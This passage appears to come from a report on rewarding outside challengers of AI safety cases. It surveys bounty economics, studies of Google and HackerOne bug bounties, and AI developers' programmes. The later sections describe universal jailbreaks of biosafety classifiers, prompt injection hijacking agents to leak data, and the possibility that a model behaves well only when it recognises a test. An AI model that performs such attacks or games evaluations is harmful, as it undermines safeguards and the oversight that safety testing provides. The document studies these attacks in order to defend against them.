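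*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. In its model, an arbitrator does better by hearing two interested parties than by relying on the arbitrator's own information, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

The argument for partisans is weaker when a contract can reward evidence directly. A bounty does this because the arbiter pays for a substantiated defeater whatever the developer then decides about release. A neutral investigator could earn money for evidence on both sides without one finding cancelling the reward for the other. However, *Partisan Advocates* finds that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial experts when contracts reward information, presumably because people who want one side to win will accept less pay to work for it.

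Beniers and colleagues also assume that nobody can forge or hide evidence. This assumption fits safety cases poorly, because the developer runs the tests and holds the logs. Emons and Fluet, in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, let the parties misrepresent evidence at a cost, and find that the adversarial and inquisitorial procedures are each better under some conditions. Beniers and colleagues' argument also doesn't allow for collusion between the two sides.

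Timing causes another difficulty. Once one partisan has found evidence, the most the other can do is restore the status quo, so the sponsor has to pay for that outcome as well. But the status quo also survives when neither partisan searches, so some of the money goes to people who did nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that the sponsor can avoid this by having the two sides search in turn and basing the second side's pay on what the first found, but this slows the decision or reduces searching.

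In a safety case, the two sides already take turns, because the developer publishes before challengers respond. For a challenger, the equivalent of restoring the status quo is showing that the developer has not established its claim. Beniers and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to pay for undermining and undercutting defeaters as well as proof that a system is dangerous.

### Paying for what can be counted

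Finding flaws is only part of what a sponsor wants from a challenger. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to pay people whose work has several parts, some of them hard to measure. In one of its examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may work harder, but they may also neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on what the tests cover.

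Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this for a building contractor. The contractor divides their time between a task the customer can measure, such as finishing on schedule, and one the customer can't, such as paying attention to detail. They will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and don't mind which task they spend it on. Any bonus for finishing on schedule then makes them spend all their time on that task, and the job is worthless without attention to detail. So the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

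A challenger's accepted defeaters are easy to count. It is harder to score a judgement about whether the whole case holds up, or a report that one section survived close scrutiny. A challenger paid only for defeaters has no financial reason to report that a section is sound, although someone deciding on a release needs to know that too.

The contractor result depends on the two tasks competing for time. If doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable task can help both. For example, someone who checks survey responses for miscounts may be more likely to notice that the survey can't support the conclusion. The result also depends on people doing some work willingly. This is plausible for researchers who worry about AI, but less so for a firm that reviews safety cases as a business.

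Where the tasks can be separated, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving them to different people, with strong incentives for the person whose work is easy to measure. They also find that employers should restrict outside work more tightly when performance is hard to measure, because other paid work draws attention away from the job. By the same reasoning, a reviewer on a fixed fee should not also be allowed to collect bounties on the same safety case.

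Even for a single task, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model favours weaker incentives when results depend heavily on luck. The best rate of pay for measured results is

v / (1 + r × k × σ²)

where v is the value of a little more effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, k is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the amount of chance in the measure. A search that succeeds one time in twenty is a very noisy measure of effort. The formula assumes that pay rises in a straight line with results, which a single large bounty doesn't, but the point about luck should still apply.

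### Expert and non-expert bug hunters

Differences in skill among challengers may solve part of the problem with easy flaws. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a software company whose product may contain severe and minor bugs. Expert hunters can look for either kind, non-experts can find only minor bugs, and criminals race the experts to the severe ones. Only the first person to find a bug gains from it.

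In this model, experts ignore minor bugs if the reward for severe ones is large enough. How large depends on how likely each kind is to exist, how many people are looking, and how much harder severe bugs are to find. Suppose that a severe bug is 20% likely to exist and a minor one 80%, that searching for severe bugs takes twice as much effort, and that ten people are looking for each. The reward for a severe bug must then be more than eight times the reward for a minor one, so the $24,000 and $3,000 payments in the worked example would be exactly on the borderline. The reward includes reputation as well as cash, so recognition can replace part of the bounty.

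Paying much more for serious flaws than for trivial ones can therefore keep experts away from the trivial ones. It doesn't help when two flaws are equally serious and one is much harder to find.

Gal-Or and colleagues also find that each hunter puts in less effort as the number of rivals grows. A company that expects ten criminals should invite only about five experts. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, another model of bug bounties, finds that more participants can make a programme less attractive to the company. Maillart and colleagues give a reason to want more people: each searcher brings different skills and can expect to find only a limited number of bugs. A small group whose members change from one safety case to the next would be a sensible compromise.

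The advice about numbers doesn't carry over directly to safety arguments. In Gal-Or and colleagues' model, somebody always finds a severe bug if one exists, and the bounty only affects whether an expert or a criminal finds it first. Without criminals, the company would have no reason to offer a bounty for severe bugs. A flaw in a safety argument may go unnoticed, so the sponsor has to care about whether anyone finds it at all.

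A bounty may also change how the developer behaves. In the first version of their paper, Gal-Or and colleagues concluded that companies with bounties release software earlier and with more bugs, because they expect outsiders to report some of the bugs afterwards. The version published in 2026 adds that this may not hold where companies are slow to sort reports or deploy fixes. An AI developer could similarly publish a weaker safety case and rely on challengers to repair it. This is one reason to finish the challenge before releasing the system.

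### When to use a bounty, a fee or a mixture

The table compares three ways of paying five searchers. It uses the same invented numbers as before and assumes that records can verify $15,000 of the cost of each $20,000 search. All three cost the same on average if everyone does the full search.

| | Pure bounty | Pure fee | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for each searcher | None | $20,000 | $15,000 |
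| Bounty | $488,000 | None | $122,000 |
| Average cost to the sponsor | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Highest cost to the sponsor | $488,000 | $100,000 | $197,000 |
| Loss to a searcher who earns no bounty | $20,000 | None | $5,000 |
| Proof that people searched | None | Records | Records |
| Financial reason to think carefully | Yes | No | Yes |

A pure bounty works best when searching takes little effort, anyone can check the result, and the sponsor doesn't need to conclude anything when nobody reports a flaw. Miscounted survey answers and reproducible failures of a safeguard fit this description. A pure fee is better when the sponsor mainly wants a judgement of the whole case, which nobody can score reliably, and can find reviewers who will do careful work without a bonus.

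Paying for both time and flaws suits searches for serious defeaters, where records can show part of the effort and a panel can usually recognise a good objection. The bounty may still draw reviewers away from judging the case as a whole, which is the multitask problem. In theory, the safest arrangement is to have separate reviewers judge the whole case for a fixed fee.

The best size for the bounty, relative to the fee, depends on how consistently arbiters judge. If competent panels often disagree about whether the same defeater is valid, a bounty adds risk for challengers without rewarding better work, so more of the money should go into fees.

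## What have software bug bounties shown about paying for flaws?

Economic models of bounties assume that people search harder when rewards are higher. The best evidence on this comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised the top reward in one of its main bug bounty programmes from $31,337 to $101,010, after hardly changing its rewards since 2013. Wang and colleagues, working at Google, compared the bugs that outsiders reported in the eighteen months before the increase with those reported in the six months after.

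### Google's reward increase

Google's engineers decide whether each report that a hunter submits describes a real flaw, and most don't. Wang and colleagues counted only confirmed security flaws, merged duplicates, and left out any found through special grants or live events. This left 957 bugs from 487 people.

The monthly total rose 37%, from about 35 bugs to 48. It is unclear whether the higher rewards caused this. Wang and colleagues fitted a trend to each period and measured the gap between the two trends at July 2024. Their best estimate was the same increase of 13 bugs a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 3 fewer to 29 more. Google also launched a separate bounty programme for its Cloud products that October, which may have attracted hunters on its own. When Wang and colleagues left out the Cloud bugs, the overall rise disappeared. This may be partly because a large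 grant drew top hunters away from ordinary bounty work in December.

The rise in discoveries of the most valuable bugs is more convincing. Google sorts its services into four tiers by how much harm a flaw in them could do. It raised rewards for the top tier by about 200% and left those for the bottom tier unchanged. Hunters found one top-tier bug every three months before the increase and more than three a month afterwards. The rise remained when Wang and colleagues left out the Cloud bugs, and they saw no clear change in two other Google programmes that kept their rewards the same. But the numbers are small, with about six top-tier bugs found in the eighteen months before the increase and twenty in the six months after.

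Some of the effort seems to have shifted away from mid-value targets. The share of bugs in the third tier, which covers Google's ordinary applications, fell by about half. The share in the bottom tier didn't fall, so paying more for serious flaws didn't stop people from sending minor ones.

Veterans, who had taken part before July 2024, found fewer bugs overall than before but more top-tier ones. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, and most never found a bug, but a few who joined after rewards increased were unusually productive. The larger rewards seem to have changed what some skilled people worked on and attracted a few more skilled people.

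The effect of Google's higher rewards may not last. Top-tier finds tapered off later in 2025, possibly because hunters had already found the easier ones. By then other companies had raised their rewards and hunters were using AI tools, so the later figures are weak evidence of what Google's increase did.

### Elasticity

As Google's average payment per bug rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, the number of bugs found per month rose by 37%. Economists express this response as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. Dividing 37% by 177% gives an elasticity of about 0.21. At that rate, doubling the average payment would bring in about 21% more bugs.

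For top-tier bugs, the elasticity was 7.24, because finds rose by 900% while the average payment rose by 124%. The 95% confidence interval is wide (2.2 to 32.4), as expected for an estimate that starts from six bugs. The latest version of the paper gives an elasticity of 1.34 for reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good and 0.24 for bugs of high or critical severity. An earlier version gave 2.16 (interval 0.7 to 9.0) and 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65), respectively. Finds of severe bugs therefore responded weakly to the rise in pay, while the response in exceptionally good reports could have been anything from modest to very strong.

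Hunters found five or six additional severe bugs a month, but severe bugs were already much more common than top-tier ones, so the proportional rise was far smaller. One possible reason is that a bug's tier depends on the service it affects, and its severity on what an attacker could do with it. Hunters can choose to search a more valuable service, but they have much less control over how serious the flaws they find there will be.

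Average payments are also an imperfect measure of price. In the two programmes that kept their rewards the same, the average payment per bug still rose by 76%, presumably because hunters happened to find a different mix of bugs. The same effect could explain some of the change in Google's average payment.

When higher bounties attract few extra reports, each extra bug is expensive. Google's monthly spending, estimated by multiplying the number of bugs by the average payment, rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. Some of that money bought more valuable bugs, but a sponsor that raises a bounty also pays more for flaws that people would have reported at the old price.

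### Why did hunters on HackerOne seem less responsive?

Before the Google study, the main estimate came from *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021). It used private data from the bounty platform HackerOne, where Ng worked. The data covered August 2014 to January 2020 and included more than 50,000 valid reports. The paper related the number of valid reports a programme received each month to its average bounty, its age, how quickly it resolved reports, and the company's size, fame and industry.

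They estimated that the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size was 0.1 to 0.2 for a typical programme. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and they estimated that doubling the bounty would bring in about one more every two months. They concluded that money was not hunters' main motive, and that companies with little to spend could still benefit from a bounty.

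This conflicts with the Google results less than it appears to. Wang and colleagues' elasticity for all bugs, 0.21, is almost the same as Sridhar and Ng's. The large response at Google was in valuable bugs, and Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity. If a company on HackerOne doubled its bounty and received the same number of reports about much worse flaws, Sridhar and Ng's method would show no response. They thought they had probably underestimated the elasticity for this reason.

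The programmes also attracted different people. The median bounty in the HackerOne data was $367. HackerOne's managers told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about price because they want experience and exposure, while the best hunters care more because they have plenty of other offers. Google's increase was also large and sudden, so hunters may have been more likely to notice it than ordinary differences between companies' bounties.

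Neither study is a randomised experiment. Sridhar and Ng's full model left more than 60% of the variation in reports unexplained, and they could not account for how much software each programme opened to hunters. But together the two studies suggest that a larger bounty has little effect on how many flaws people report and may strongly affect which flaws they look for.

### Are bounties cheaper than employing people?

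Early research on bug bounties was mostly about whether they saved money. According to *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for its Chrome browser over three years, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. The average bounty was roughly $1,160 for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox. Outside hunters found about a quarter of the security flaws that each browser's maker fixed and announced.

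According to the trade publication Network Computing, the Chrome programme cost $485 a day and the Firefox programme $658, compared with about $500 for one developer on a browser security team. The researchers estimated that bounties were 2 to 100 times as cost-effective as hiring, a range too wide to help a company much in setting a budget. But most hunters who earned anything had received only one reward, and bounty work rarely paid as well as a full-time job.

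Chrome paid a little for most bugs and a lot for a few, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. Chrome also paid more bounties, but two programmes are too few to separate the effect of the payment rule from that of other differences, such as how the browsers were built.

In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson collected public data on 212 HackerOne programmes in the winter of 2018–19. The average programme cost about $84,000 a year for 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical. They compared this with the cost of hiring a software engineer in London for a year, about $65,000.

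Sridhar and Ng point out that this comparison excludes the platform's fees and the time a company's own staff spend managing the programme and sorting reports. That time can be considerable. They report that programmes open to everyone attract 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones, but about ten times as many invalid reports. The burden has since grown, and AI-written junk reports led the software project curl to end its bounty. Walshe and Simpson also acknowledge that they didn't know how many flaws an engineer would find or prevent in a year, which a company would need to know to choose between hiring one and running a bounty.

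Whether outsiders find flaws that employees would miss may matter more than how much they cost. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and found that outside hunters reported significantly different types of flaw from the companies' own security teams. This is good evidence that hunters add to what internal teams find. But the flaws they reported also differed from those that criminals exploited, so some of the bounty money probably went on flaws that no attacker would have used.

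These costs are low because most bugs are quick to judge and many are quick to find. At $1,500 a day, the six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case would have cost about $117,000, more than an average bounty programme spent on rewards in a year.

### Hunters move on, and find the same things

A new bounty programme gets most of its reports early. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016 and found that discoveries declined along a steady curve. On that curve, a programme receives about 40% as many reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 20% as many by the end of the first year. Later bugs paid more on average, but not enough to make up for the lower chance of finding one. Hunters could earn more by trying many programmes than by sticking with one.

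Other researchers have only partly confirmed this pattern. Sridhar and Ng also found that older programmes received fewer reports, but Walshe and Simpson found that reports came in at a fairly constant rate after the initial rush.

The studies disagree more about whether new programmes draw hunters away from existing ones. Maillart and colleagues estimated that each new programme launched in a month reduced the number of reports to every existing programme by between one and two. Sridhar and Ng objected that the cause could run the other way, because companies may launch programmes when they see others receiving many reports. They instead predicted the number of launches from the number of data breaches made public over the previous nine months, since breaches might prompt companies to start a programme, and found no significant effect. But their estimate was imprecise, and they warned that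 hunters could become scarce if the market kept growing.

Wang and colleagues found that only a handful of hunters switched between the Google programme that raised its rewards and the two that did not, probably because each covers different software and requires different knowledge. Hunters may move much more easily between similar websites than between specialised systems.

Competition also produces duplicate reports. A second hunter who finds the same bug usually earns nothing, even after weeks of work. In *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, a study of teams in a hacking contest, Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021) mention in passing that 30 to 40% of submissions are duplicates, but they did not measure this themselves. Atefi and colleagues measured lower rates, about 18% of valid Chromium reports in an average year and 21%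 of Firefox reports (1,262 of 6,066). Their rates are lower partly because they removed repeat reports by the same person.

Duplicate reports waste hunters' time, but they help indicate how many flaws remain. If several people independently find the same flaws, there may be few others left to find. Atefi and colleagues found that people rediscovered only about 9% of the known flaws in the versions of Chromium and Firefox that the public used. Chromium had well over a thousand outside reporters, and they mostly found different flaws, which suggests that many others had not been found at all. The companies usually fixed a flaw within about eighty days, which limited the time for a second person to find it, so the true overlap is probably somewhat higher. Even so, the low figure is a reason not to treat an unclaimed bounty as strong evidence that no flaws remain.

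### What hunters say they want

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their work, then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors. They also interviewed 24 hunters to find out why the factors mattered.

Bug hunters rated money highest among the benefits, closely followed by learning. Akgul and colleagues calculated scores from the ratings to predict which of two benefits a hunter would rate higher. Money scored 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would rate money above learning about 53% of the time, and above gifts such as branded clothing about 94% of the time. Reputation ranked near the bottom, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had treated it as a major motive.

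Sridhar and Ng inferred from the low elasticity that hunters care mostly about things other than money, whereas hunters say they put money first. Hunters can be motivated mainly by money and still respond weakly to higher rewards, because they also consider their chance of finding a bug and getting paid for it. Seven of the interviewees said a programme's price list was a poor guide to what they would earn. When choosing a programme, hunters rated its scope, meaning the systems and types of flaw it covers, above the reward. Most of the interviewees preferred a broad scope because it gave them more places to look.

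A sponsor with a fixed budget might do better to open up more of its system than to raise the bounty, because wider access raises a hunter's chance of finding a flaw and may also reduce the effort of searching.

Slow or missing replies put bug hunters off most. Disappointing rulings came a close second, usually because the company had rated a bug as less serious than the hunter had. Both ranked well above duplicate reports and fear of legal threats. Seven interviewees thought pay should reflect effort as well as results.

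Sridhar and Ng describe an arrangement in which Google pays established bug hunters a retainer for taking part regularly, plus bonuses for what they find. Jack Cable, one of HackerOne's leading hunters, found this attractive, and other companies were starting to copy it. The arrangement is close to the mix of fee and bounty that in theory suits difficult searches, but neither Sridhar and Ng nor Wang and colleagues measured whether it finds more flaws than a bounty alone.

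Akgul and colleagues recruited mainly people who had already published a bug report, so their survey included few who had tried bounty work and given up. Those people might rank unpaid searches and duplicate reports much higher among their complaints.

### From bugs to safety arguments

Google's experience suggests that sponsors can use money to direct attention. If a scheme pays for defeaters according to their effect on the conclusion, challengers should start with the steps that matter most rather than the wording. The money would probably influence a few capable people more than a crowd, and a scheme for safety arguments would have a smaller pool to draw on than Google's programme, which already had hundreds of veterans when it raised its rewards.

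The early rush of reports would also suit safety cases, because a developer mainly needs challengers in the weeks before a release, whereas a company that runs a bounty on a website for ten years has to keep hunters interested. Each new model brings a new or revised safety case, with some new flaws to find. However, hunters may report the easy flaws first, and a developer that closes the scheme after a few weeks may never hear about the difficult ones.

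The way companies settle bounty disputes is harder to transfer to challenges to AI safety claims. In bounties for software and AI models, an engineer can usually repeat an attack, yet disagreements over rulings are still among hunters' main complaints. Challengers whose objections rest on judgement would have more to disagree about, so quick replies and written reasons would matter even more to them.

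Objections to an argument are also harder to count than software faults. Wang and colleagues could calculate an elasticity because Google's engineers trace reports to faults in its software, and two reports of the same fault count as one. But if one challenger said that a test was too short and another said it was too easy, an arbiter could reasonably treat these as two defeaters or as one complaint about a weak test. If a sponsor doubled its bounty and received twice as many defeaters, it would still have to judge whether challengers had found more problems or had split the same problems into more objections.

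Finally, a company can usually fix a bug by changing the software. A developer can answer a defeater by running a better test, but it can also narrow its claim, as OLMo's makers did over legal advice, and leave the system unchanged. Some defeaters have no fix at present, such as the worry that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The developer then has to decide whether to release the system anyway. Bug bounties provide little evidence about that decision, because companies seldom have to withdraw a product over a single bug.

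## What do AI developers pay outsiders to find today?

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, it asked people not to submit safety problems with its models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company excluded these problems because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and take specialists a lot of research to investigate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now pay for reports of some safety problems, but mostly ones that an engineer can reproduce and fix like a software bug.

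The largest safety rewards are for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past a model's safeguards on many dangerous questions. The table gives the latest published terms for each programme.

| Programme | What qualifies | Who may enter | Top reward | May finders publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Security holes in its products | Anyone | $172,000 with bonuses | Once OpenAI agrees |
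| OpenAI, safety | Harmful acts by AI agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Anyone | $7,500 | Once OpenAI agrees |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety test | Vetted applicants | $50,000 | No |
| Anthropic, safeguards | Universal jailbreaks that defeat set biological questions | Vetted applicants and invited researchers | $35,000 | No |
| Google, AI products | Harmful acts by its AI products, data leaks, theft of models | Anyone | $20,000 | Yes, within its rules |

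The developers do much of the judging themselves. OpenAI's staff sort the reports and decide what they are worth, Google decides whether flaws outside its listed categories qualify, and Anthropic chooses the questions that a jailbreak must get the model to answer.

### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI's security bounty covers ordinary vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The company raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*). *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a further increase in November 2026. OpenAI still pays at most $100,000 for the flaw itself, and only for an exceptional one. The usual limit for a critical flaw in a core product is $30,000. Bonuses for well-documented reports and for hunters who keep taking part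 can bring the total to $172,000.

Most bug hunters will probably gain more from the increases in rewards below the maximum. On average, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports 409 rewarded flaws in the programme's first three years. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* puts the recent average reward at $590.95 in spring 2026, when the top reward was already $100,000.

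OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty to the public in March 2026, for problems that could cause harm but aren't security holes. Many of them involve agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. For example, in a prompt injection attack, text hidden in a web page might hijack a visitor's agent and make it reveal private information. The top reward at launch was $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems that the finder also explains how to fix, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The top reward for security flaws is now about 23 times as large, which gives hunters who can do both kinds of work a good reason to prefer security.

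The public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI pays for some of them privately. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten biological and chemical questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and covered the model only in the Codex desktop application. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the biology programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but did not say whether anyone had won the earlier rewards.

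### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic has published more about the results of its bounties. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard it had not yet deployed. The safeguard is a set of filters trained on written rules about what a model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, participants received ten forbidden questions and had to get detailed answers to all of them. JikGuard's *Anthropic offers $20,000 to whoever can jailbreak its new AI safety system* reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak.

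Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and that four teams earned $55,000 between them. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another with a borderline universal one, and the other two with several separate jailbreaks. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and contests like this one are called red-teaming arenas. The security company Gray Swan runs one where people compete for cash prizes by breaking AI models.

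Anthropic has since returned to private testing, with higher rewards. In May 2025, its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for breaking a newer, unreleased version of the classifiers. By June 2026 the top reward was $35,000, according to the essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

Google pays up to $20,000 for the most serious kinds of flaw in its most important AI products. Qualifying flaws include harmful actions by an AI product, leaks of a user's private data, and theft of a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model). Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks that produce forbidden content or for false statements by a model. Longpre and colleagues found that Google sends reports about content to a separate channel. Quinn notes that Microsoft has also extended its bounties to AI.

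### Are OpenAI's safety payments too few and too small?

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises all these programmes as too narrow and OpenAI's safety bounty as ungenerous. When the essay appeared in June 2026, OpenAI had paid for only six reports of safety flaws, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250.

OpenAI didn't open the programme to the public until March 2026, so the essay's start date of July 2025 may make the six rewards look more spread out than they were. Quinn counted two rewarded flaws within days of the public launch. If most of the six came after it, OpenAI was rewarding at most about two flaws a month, compared with about eleven a month in the security bounty's first three years. That rate is still low, but the programme was new.

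The low payments are harder to excuse. The average of $250 is also OpenAI's minimum, so it paid the minimum for every flaw it rewarded in those three months. The essay suggests that OpenAI's systems may have few serious flaws left to find. It also considers that too few people may know about the bounty, or that OpenAI may interpret its rules to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it accepts or rejects.

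The essay also objects to the requirement that a flaw be reproducible at least half the time. OpenAI's announcement applies this threshold only to prompt injection and data theft through it. For other harmful acts by agents, a report has to show "plausible and material harm". The rules quoted in the essay also allow less reliable attacks if the result is serious enough and the finder can show it wasn't a fluke.

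The threshold may still exclude attacks that matter. An injection that works one time in ten and reaches 10,000 agents would hijack about 1,000 of them. A rule based on expected harm would account for such attacks better than a fixed success rate, but it would be more work for OpenAI's staff to apply.

The essay's complaints about the biology bounty were accurate in June, when the bounty covered one product for about three months and offered $25,000. OpenAI has since addressed two of them by raising the reward and making the programme permanent, but the programme still admits only people who can show relevant experience.

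### Exploits and arguments

The essay proposes that developers pay outsiders to find more kinds of dangerous behaviour. A more basic criticism would still apply, which is that these schemes pay for exploits (working attacks) and exclude objections to the developer's safety argument. The published terms mostly support this criticism. Anthropic won't reward a security report unless its staff can reproduce the problem from it, and METR's complaint that Anthropic's staff survey was too small wouldn't qualify for a reward under any programme in the table.

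However, an exploit can defeat part of a safety argument. In its published argument for the model GPT-5.6, OpenAI claims that causing severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers throughout the chain, so the remaining safeguards should still stop severe harm if an attacker completes one step. A universal jailbreak is good evidence that one barrier has failed. But the argument also depends on the barriers not sharing a weakness, and a challenger can't earn a bounty by explaining why they might share one.

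Attacks on a finished product may never reveal that one of its layers of protection is weak. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside review in which OpenAI let SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, test the model with some safeguards switched off. With the separate filters disabled, an early version rarely refused the requests in one biosecurity test, unlike earlier models. Versions with all the production safeguards refused every request in that test, so attacking a complete version with those requests would not have revealed that the model's own refusals had nearly disappeared. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request even without the filters.

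Bias bounties, an earlier type of scheme, came closer to rewarding arguments. In 2021, Twitter held a week-long contest to find bias in the tool it used to crop pictures. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Twitter gave entrants the model, the code and its published analysis of the tool's bias, and asked them to add something substantially new. Entrants had to explain why a harm mattered and how they had measured it. Four judges scored the entries, and five winners shared $7,000.

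Twitter's scoring rules drew criticism because harms that affected more people earned more points, which discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups. Twitter also didn't publish the winners' scores. Opening the tool to critics was fairly safe, because Twitter had already partly withdrawn it. Twitter never held another bias bounty, and the overview found only four other organisations with them by late 2024, all American.

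OpenAI ran a similarly open-ended contest in 2022 for feedback on ChatGPT's harmful or mistaken answers. Rethink Priorities reports that OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for using its models. One researcher thought none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, and mainly blamed the contest's design. In future, this researcher would ask each entrant for several examples pointing to one underlying problem, much as the DEF CON judges did.

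Rethink Priorities recommends that an independent organisation define thresholds for dangerous abilities and pay the public up to $1 million for showing that a model crosses one. This would still reward demonstrations, but a successful entry would directly rebut an argument that the model is safe because it lacks the ability, and the developer would not judge the entries. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that a trial would cost up to $500,000 and take about four months of staff time.

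### What a safeguard bounty does to a safety claim

A safety case might rely on a filter to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. How much a successful jailbreak damages that case depends on what the developer claimed about the filter. If the developer claimed that no universal jailbreak exists, finding one refutes the claim. If it claimed that jailbreaks are hard to find and that it fixes them quickly, the claim can still be true after someone finds one, and the time they took is useful evidence for or against it.

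OpenAI's argument for GPT-5.6 relies partly on quick repair. OpenAI promises to reproduce, mitigate and retest jailbreaks that people report. It also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. If a person then finds one, fixing it doesn't explain why the search missed it. Until OpenAI can explain that, the search is weaker evidence that no similar jailbreaks remain.

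Anthropic's first trial is more informative than most unclaimed bounties, because the company reported how many people tried and for how long. But the system in that trial could easily have been as breakable as the one in the public challenge, where one team out of 339 participants found a clear universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 people in the first trial had a 1 in 339 chance of finding one, there was a 58% chance that nobody would.

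The comparison is rough because the two trials tested different versions of the classifiers and people spent different amounts of time on them, some working in teams. But it shows why a developer shouldn't treat the failure of 183 attackers as proof that a safeguard will hold against many more.

A model can also give dangerous answers without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak attempts still succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first generation of classifiers, down from 86% without them. In the first trial, someone who got detailed answers to nine of the ten questions would not have counted as successful, but might still have obtained something harmful.

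The terms of a bounty also limit its value as evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered only the Codex desktop application, so an unclaimed reward would be weak evidence about the same model in ChatGPT. Challengers' failure to get five answers also wouldn't prove that a person couldn't get useful help with a weapon. A safety case needs a separate argument that the test represents the danger, just as it does when results on hacking puzzles are used to judge the risk to power grids.

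### Do confidentiality terms buy silence?

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings secret. Publishing a working jailbreak for biological questions before the developer has fixed it could help anyone who reads it obtain dangerous information. OpenAI's security bounty has a similar rule for software vulnerabilities. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, participants must keep the details confidential until the company authorises disclosure, typically within 90 days.

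The confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty is much broader. It covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications, and the published summary gives no end date. Taken literally, it would prevent a participant from revealing that the safeguard had failed within an hour, or that OpenAI had refused to pay for a successful attack. Both facts would matter to someone judging the safety case and would be of little use to an attacker.

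Nobody has measured how often such terms lead to the silence that Rethink Priorities warns about. The risk seems greatest in private programmes, because participants sign before they know what they will find. In a public programme, a participant who finds something alarming can at least consider giving up the reward and publishing the finding.

Secrecy can also keep a warning from other developers. Longpre and colleagues point out that some flaws affect many companies' models and the company that receives a report does not usually pass it on. A participant who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement with one developer may not be free to warn the others.

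Developers could release the facts that bear on their safety claims without revealing dangerous details. Anthropic and HackerOne disclosed how many people took part in the first trial and the public challenge, and how many succeeded. Fifteen days after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, SecureBio published both the weakness it had found in the model and OpenAI's response, without giving instructions for an attack. Readers of a safety case could learn a good deal from similar figures for every private bounty and from how long each fix took.

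### Legal protection and FLARE-AI

People who test a model outside a bounty programme may break the developer's terms of use, and risk losing their account or facing legal action. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to pursue people who do such research in good faith. Anthropic (2026) had one for its programme for reporting security flaws, which it has since merged into its security bounty. HackerOne's records list protection for AI research as a separate item, so a general safe harbour may not cover someone testing a model's safety. Supporters of wider protection want companies to cover safety research explicitly and to stop suspending the accounts of people who do it.

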